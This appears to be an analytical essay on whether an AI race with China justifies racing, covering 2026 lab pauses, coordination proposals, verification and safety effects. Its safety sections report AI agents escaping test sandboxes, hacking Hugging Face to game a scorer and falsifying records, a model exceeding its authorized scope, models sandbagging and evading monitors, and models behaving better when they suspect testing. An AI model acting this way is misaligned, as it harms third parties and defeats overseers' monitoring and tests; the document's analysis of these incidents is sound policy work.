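1. China is going ahead, and wouldn't stop even if it could confirm that America had.
2. The winner would gain a large advantage, and the loser couldn't soon copy it or hold it off with nuclear weapons.
3. Racing would lengthen America's lead and not simply bring the finish closer.
4. China wouldn't respond with an attack that led to a major war.
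5. The added risk of losing control would be small compared with the danger of defeat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They think it is implausible that China is certain to race, and that America can influence what China does through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Items on the list also conflict, because a larger advantage for the winner gives the loser a stronger reason to attack.

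A government could still decide to race without being certain of every item. Suppose racing would cut the chance of China building superintelligence first from 40 percent to 20, and that China would use a win to dominate America half the time. Racing then lowers the risk of domination by 10 percentage points. Suppose it also raises the risk of nuclear war or loss of control by 3 points, and American leaders consider those catastrophes three times as bad as domination. The added risk then counts as 9 points, so racing is narrowly better. If nuclear deterrence meant that a Chinese win led to domination only one time in five, the benefit would fall to 4 points, and racing would be a clear mistake.

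Anyone who supports a race should be able to offer their own rough estimates in place of these numbers. Aschenbrenner describes the advantage in detail but doesn't estimate the added risk. Zuckerberg does neither, and claims only that falling behind would be worse.

Governments also have options between sprinting and stopping. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Better security at the labs would also fit this approach, since it would make American models harder to steal without requiring anyone to cut short a safety test.

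## What companies and governments have done when asked to slow down

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each more than once stopped work that they could have continued. This is evidence against premise 2, which says that no competitor can risk holding back. How strong the evidence is depends on what they stopped, for how long, and whether anyone overtook them. A week's pause that a company could easily absorb is only weak evidence against the premise.

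The first big request came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no lab stopped. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause would have made little sense then. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, so the labs would have had no good use for the time.

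### A promise with an escape clause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of capability before it had the matching protections ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, does not include the promise to pause.

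Anthropic's main reason was very close to premise 2. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that making commitments alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

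*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI, explains a less flattering reason that Anthropic also gave. Under the old policy, reaching a new level of capability triggered expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached that level.

This is strong evidence for premise 2, because Anthropic had staked its reputation on caution. But the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. In 2026 Anthropic replaced strict rules that it could relax if rivals were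 lax with looser rules that it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. The company did not weaken any protection already in place.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to match a rival's more effective protections if it can do so at a similar cost. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would do better to let the rival bear that cost alone. A promise to reciprocate makes more sense in a trust dilemma, but promises are easy to make. The promise is less informative than what Anthropic did nine months later, when it delayed its next model even though its rivals had reached no agreement and no new law bound them.

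### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Did rivals gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents broke into another company | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for most, until August 28 for the largest run | Unclear |
| Anthropic, August | Its models breached outside organizations during tests | Riskier training environments, outside hacking tests, new product features | Several weeks | No obvious lasting loss |
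| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI says the pause had a competitive cost |
| OpenAI, September | A model overstepped its limits in internal tests | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Possibly |
| Meta, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | The launch of its Muse model | Months | Unclear, as Meta was already behind |
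| Anthropic, November | No incident, by its own account | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Too early to say |

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic had smaller incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. Axios adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

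Some changes lasted longer than the pauses. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI added monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and to pause the model automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task.

OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work but was shorter. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and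 Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

Late that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Customers did not get the model, but OpenAI could still study it and use what it learned in the next one. Meta's delay of Muse likewise held back a product. Zuckerberg cited that delay in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

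Anthropic's November delay came earlier in the development process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies need to slow down. Anthropic put off pretraining from November to January so it would have time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the company also moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

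### What the pauses cost

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Outsiders can't easily measure that disadvantage. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google ranks the last one first on an index of coding agents. Google may have won customers while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Google had probably done most of the work on those models before OpenAI paused, so the releases don't show that the 11-day pause let Google overtake any competitor.

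Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Share prices can jump for many reasons, and one day proves little, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors were convinced that the slightest delay loses the race.

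Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, the delay uses up 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. Zuckerberg considers two months incredibly valuable, and six weeks is more than two-thirds of that.

Anthropic will still be moving fast, however. METR recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If it kept up that pace but lost six full weeks of work in a year, the remaining 46 weeks would bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual loss should be smaller, since other research continues while pretraining is paused.

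These pauses may have been good business and not real restraint. After its agents broke into someone else's computers, OpenAI had customers, investigators and possible lawsuits to think about. But that explanation doesn't support premise 2, because if stopping is sometimes the profitable choice, competition does not always force a company to keep going.

So the premise is false in its strongest form, because leading companies have held back while rivals kept working, and they survived. They have not shown that they could do it for long. Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, which would take roughly nine to seventeen delays as long as Anthropic's. A company that is six to twelve months ahead of China can delay by six weeks and stay ahead, but if it stopped alone for a year, it would probably lose its entire lead. A slowdown long enough to meet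 Amodei's goal would therefore require rivals to slow down too.

### Attempts to slow down together

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development.

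The institute campaigns for a ban, and many people will agree that a product that sounds dangerous should be proven safe first. But later figures also suggest widespread worry. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, wrote that 91 percent of Americans think AI needs safeguards and 73 percent fear it could threaten human survival, according to the Ukrainian news report *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (Інше ТВ, 2026). None of these questions covered how much people would give up for a slowdown, or whether they would want one if China kept going.

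At the November 2026 midterms, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Votes are stronger evidence than polls, but Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. And if a town votes down a data center, it may just be built in the next county.

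The companies prefer the word "pacing" to "pausing". They signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay, which proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
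3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised to do the same, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports. A trust dilemma can begin to resolve this way, when one company moves first, giving up little, and another follows. But the step only makes the labs easier to watch. Neither company agreed to slow its training, and Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* (2026) points out that the essay contains no timetable, no limit on computing power and no common measure of how much each lab should slow down.

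The second step also has a legal problem. Competition law may prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, whatever their motives, so the labs would need the government's help. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but doesn't provide that help. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

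In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks the companies shouldn't set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A general slowdown would suit the leader because it would help keep everyone in their current places. Roussel and colleagues' model gives another reason to expect the leader to propose a slowdown, since a company with a comfortable lead can sometimes pause when one that is behind can't. Both points are good reasons to give the decisions to someone other than Amodei, though neither makes the proposal wrong.

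In the spring, Williams and Freund complained that Amodei's company, being so worried about collective action, ought to push harder for regulation. By November 30, Amodei was calling for a law in his second essay that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let officials block dangerous releases. He now says he will make pushing for regulation a priority.

The most original part of the plan is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model may help build its successor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit at today's pace. The wait also doesn't limit the size of each improvement.

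The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which the industry could raise as safety methods improve. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, which suggests they don't think building it is inevitable. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as wanting many companies to succeed, not a race with a "sole winner".

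They suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI has published its progress on this measure, but outsiders can't check the figures because they come from internal code.

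Labs also can't easily compare their scores, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits. One reason is that they may cut text into different pieces. Suppose two models each give a word a 1 in 16 chance of coming next. The first treats the word as one piece, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The second cuts it into two pieces and gives each a 1 in 4 chance, so its perplexity is only 4. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, so a lab could stay below the threshold while its model became far more capable.

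### What governments have agreed to

Trump has repeatedly rejected limits on the pace of AI. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His administration has also ruled out compulsory licensing of new models before release. According to Premise 2, rivalry leaves a government no choice, but Trump also opposes regulation for reasons unrelated to rivalry and calls the technology "almost completely good", as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His refusal shows that this government doesn't want to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a government that wanted to could.

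Trump has been more willing to talk to China. On September 25 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about incidents. The name is misleading, because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI of any kind. In the Chinese text, it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

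In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had launched an AI dialogue and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his remarks. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, and that the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

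VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even a written agreement would have restricted how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. A warning channel is still useful, because a government that hears about an accident promptly is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But taking part in these talks doesn't require either country to slow down.

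Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, companies could not modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, and people who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

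Both versions of the bill are still in committee. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive it in January, when Landes expects Democrats to control both chambers. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, which is unlikely, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. The law would also bind only the United States. The bill calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, but Congress can't make China sign one.

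### What an enforceable slowdown would need

To rely on one another's restraint, labs and governments would need inspectors, penalties, a count of the chips, and a limit that outsiders can measure, but they have each of these only in part.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable limit | Proposed thresholds for computing power and perplexity | A measure that labs accept and outsiders can check |
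| Chip accounting | Very few chipmakers, and licenses for some exports | A register of who has the chips and where |
| Inspection | Evaluators working inside Anthropic, and a pilot review at OpenAI | A legal right of entry, and anything similar in China |
| Penalties | Disclosure laws in some places, and American bills in committee | Power to stop a dangerous training run |
| An international agreement | US–China talks and an incident channel | Any shared limit on development |

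To keep track of advanced chips, manufacturers would record each one's serial number and buyer, owners would report where they installed it, and inspectors would check those reports against site visits and electricity use. How thorough the inspectors would have to be depends on the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would take around 290 days to reach the threshold, and 10,000 would take around 29 days.

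Inspectors would therefore have to notice a few thousand missing chips, and far more have already gone missing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Anyone who gathered 140,000 H100s in one place could reach the bill's threshold in about two days. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, so gathering that many would be difficult, but today's export controls can't account for every chip. An agreement that China had signed might work better, since Chinese officials would have a reason to help count the chips.

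Counting chips could verify a cap on computing power, but not Amodei's waiting period, which concerns what a lab does with its chips. To check that, an inspector has to work inside the lab and read records of what each model did. METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests this is possible. Its staff reviewed internal data, interviewed employees and estimated how fast the company was advancing, which is roughly what an inspector of a slowdown would have to do. But Anthropic had invited METR, and a lab that meant to cheat would either invite no one or keep its secret project out of the records.

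Penalties are the least developed part. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to assess or disclose serious risks, and the EU can restrict the sale of a dangerous model in Europe. None of these laws sets a maximum pace of development. The Sanders bill would go further. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the new department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system or make it inoperative. Countries would need different penalties for each other, such as a ban on selling chips to any country that broke the agreement. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it could offer to relax the restrictions in return for compliance. Amodei wants to keep them even while the two countries coordinate, which would leave the United States with less to offer.

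The history of nuclear inspection gives an idea of how long this might take. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons program, partly at a complex they had been visiting. Governments agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997, but some countries still haven't accepted them.

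## What racing does to safety

Chip registers, inspectors and penalties are worth the trouble only if hurrying makes AI more dangerous. It does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but only because every team in the model can trade safety for speed. We need evidence from real labs to know whether they make that trade.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics as one of several "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. Any of these could lead to the same incident, so blaming racing in particular requires some reason to think the lab would have acted differently without a rival, such as a document or insider account that cites competition as the cause.

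### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented AI failure of 2026 began during a safety test. In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems, to find out how dangerous its models were. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many found a way to communicate, some reached the internet, and together they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

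Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

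Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the models had decided to steal the answers. Most people shared that view at the time. METR gave a different explanation a month later. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

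Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), yet 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from that group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that some earlier training had rewarded models for similar cheating, which may have taught them to keep trying.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others, so the group did not act with a single hostile purpose. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents falsified records, though only in small ways. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. An unreleased research model accounted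 for most of the rest.

METR's figures are probably about right, but the investigators had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read most of the transcripts, and their data was missing some activity. They also agreed to study only what the agents did, not OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so their report can't show whether the company was in a hurry.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Since three companies had similar failures, one careless team is probably not the cause. All three companies are in the race, but they also face the same technical problem. Toner says that developers had long expected such an incident and that the world's best engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

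### Did competition cause it?

OpenAI missed warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, which is what we would expect if racing had left it too little time for safety. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same activity, and they let the evaluation continue. In early July OpenAI closed some of the gaps and restarted its tests, and the break-in followed within days. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible.

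OpenAI may have been in too much of a hurry to investigate, or the people who saw the first signs may not have told the people who handled the later ones. OpenAI blames poor escalation and missing monitors, and mentions no deadline or rival. But a company that has received a subpoena, as OpenAI has from Alabama's attorney general, would be unlikely to volunteer that it had rushed. So we know that OpenAI missed warnings, but not whether racing was the reason.

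There is better evidence of the effect on testing time from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, compared with months previously. Eight anonymous sources familiar with the process attributed the change to pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient.

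That same month, OpenAI included a similar idea in its revised rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. This shows that a rival's conduct can affect OpenAI's standards, though, as with Anthropic's exceptions for reckless competitors, it doesn't prove that OpenAI ever lowered them.

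Secrecy is harder to blame on the race. Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had not explained how the models worked together or how its internal controls might have failed. OpenAI published a long technical report a month later. Toner points out that no American policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably also escapes the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. A company without competitors would still worry about lawsuits and embarrassment, so it might disclose just as little.

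Competition had one small but clear effect on METR's report. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning and removed some figures. A company with no rivals would have less reason to do that. The harm was slight, since METR says it could still describe nearly everything that mattered to its conclusions. Separately, METR admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its editing.

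A race could also draw staff and computing power away from safety. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning and flagged bad behavior. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go towards training or serving models, so a company in a race has a reason to do less of it. But OpenAI doesn't say that it left the tests unmonitored to save computing power.

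The most direct testimony about resources comes from Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He blamed the focus on products rather than pressure from rivals, though the two are hard to separate in a competitive industry.

Grey and Segerie reproduce the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their plans to prevent an existential disaster. Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D-minus, and the other five an F. The institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, so it is bound to grade strictly. The grades are also more than a year old, and they don't show why the companies had prepared so badly.

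Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would have all these effects and also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Their reasoning is plausible, but they mostly cite other people's arguments rather than documented cases. The evidence that competition has cut testing time is fairly good. The evidence on secrecy and resources is weaker, and nobody has shown that racing caused the Hugging Face incident.

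### Models that notice when they are being tested

Even a lab with plenty of time needs tests it can trust. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. They then tried the models on 26 evaluations unlike anything in that training, covering more than 180 environments.

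After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested. A model misbehaved less when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognized that they were being tested.

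A low rate of misbehavior in tests doesn't guarantee a low rate in real use, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves 4 percent of the time when it doesn't realize it is in a test. It would misbehave in 0.4 percent of tests overall. If it never suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave 4 percent of the time, ten times as often. These numbers are made up, and the study didn't measure how o3 behaves with real customers.

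### A model that is harder to read

The researchers could tell that the models suspected a test because the models had said so in their written reasoning. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, is one of the few ways to find out why a model did something. In mid-2025, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers put their names to a paper that described chains of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

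About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's chain of thought (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra's chain of thought was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of the model's misbehavior. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote there. On OpenAI's measure of that ability, reported by Forkast, Sol scored 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent.

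OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed its model Astra to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text.

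On most other measures, OpenAI says Astra is safer than Sol:

| Measure | Change from Sol to Astra | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehavior flagged in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half as many flags | Better |
| Resistance to users who try to bypass the model's safeguards | Significantly higher | Better |
| Unauthorized or destructive actions in realistic office work | Significantly less likely | Better |
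| Evidence of misbehavior in the written reasoning | Less likely to appear | Worse |
| Control over its own written reasoning | 16.1% to 60.9% | Worse |

The bad results make the good ones harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor flags 90 of those cases. If Astra misbehaves 50 times and the monitor works just as well, the monitor will raise 45 flags. It will also raise 45 flags if Astra misbehaves 100 times but hides it better, so that the monitor catches only 45 percent of cases. Astra also does better than Sol on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so it has probably improved, though perhaps by less than the drop in flags suggests.

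Astra may also be a case of a company deploying a system it doesn't fully understand. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal work through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

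This is how a race to the bottom would work. A lab that kept to a more readable design would bear the full loss of efficiency, and its rivals could take its customers. But Kokotajlo was predicting what rivals might do, and OpenAI may have chosen the less readable design because it is cheaper to run, which would appeal to a monopolist too. It is more troubling that OpenAI released Astra after finding it harder to monitor, although it added monitoring at considerable cost.

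More monitoring may not fully make up for less readable reasoning. Küsters argues that finding bad behavior in one transcript is very different from raising useful alarms across millions of them. Suppose a company runs a million tasks, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches all ten but also flags 0.1 percent of the safe tasks will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in a hundred will be real, and checking them all at 30 minutes each would take staff about 500 hours. OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors before testing them on the Hugging Face transcripts, so the results may overstate how well the monitors work.

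*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that this kind of monitoring will very probably stop working within about a year. That is a guess, and companies are still working to preserve the technique. If it is right, labs will need other ways of checking their models very soon.

### Signs that safety can keep up

However, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as "low". If that is correct, a company near the front of the race has built a very capable model that is not very dangerous. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a low rating, but it also knows the model better than anyone else, and it has published unflattering findings about its models before. Even so, the rating is only weak evidence about the next model, which may be far more capable.

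Some defenders of racing argue that slowing AI down could also slow safety research. An August 2026 study supports this argument, since automated researchers in it mitigated all ten of their target failures.

Ten out of ten is a good result, but a small sample. A method that failed on a quarter of such problems would succeed ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. People had also already identified these failures. The agents at OpenAI caused trouble in ways that the staff responsible hadn't understood, and people can't assign an automated researcher to fix a problem that nobody has noticed. They would also have to trust the systems doing the research, which is harder if they can't read the systems' reasoning.

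Some critics think safety research makes matters worse. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article that predates the current models, Tamlyn Hunt argued that imperfect fixes only encourage companies to keep building. Leike, then at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that a solution is either good enough or not.

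Hunt's conclusion is too strong, but the effect is possible. Suppose each new generation of AI carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, and a company builds five. The total risk is about 10 percent. Now suppose safety research halves the risk of each generation, which encourages the company to build twelve in the same period. The total rises to about 11 percent. If it built only eight, the total would fall to about 8 percent. So safety research reduces the total risk unless companies speed up enough to cancel the benefit, which is more likely in a race.

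### Does competition pay for safety?

Supporters of competition can reply that customers want AI they can trust. A business won't give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might empty them, so the company with the safest product should win more customers. The profits then pay for safety researchers and the computing power they need. On this view, a slowdown would take money from the companies that do most of the safety work.

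Much of this is true. Customers would notice several of Astra's improvements, such as fewer unauthorized transactions and less lost data. Zuckerberg is also right that people won't hand over sensitive tasks to agents they distrust. Anthropic's share price rose when it delayed training its next model.

But customers reward the safety they can see, and the Hugging Face incident happened in internal testing, out of their view. OpenAI later tested how likely its models were to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. The protections it gives ChatGPT customers could reduce that likelihood by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not using them in its internal tests, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Even so, the public product had far better protection than the research model that did most of the damage.

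The people harmed may not be customers. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $50 million and prevent an expected $200 million of harm, of which only $30 million would fall on the company and its users. Installing it would benefit society but lose the company $20 million. If it also delayed a release while rivals were selling, the company would lose more. Liability laws that made the company pay for the other $170 million would change its decision without directly slowing anyone down.

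Competition therefore improves safety when buyers can judge how safe a product is and suffer the consequences of misjudging it. It does much less for risks that arise before a product goes on sale or that mostly threaten people other than the buyer, and loss of control is a risk of both kinds.

### Would adoption by billions prove alignment?

Zuckerberg takes the argument about trust further in the essay Meta published, treating the use of agents by billions of people as proof that alignment is solved.

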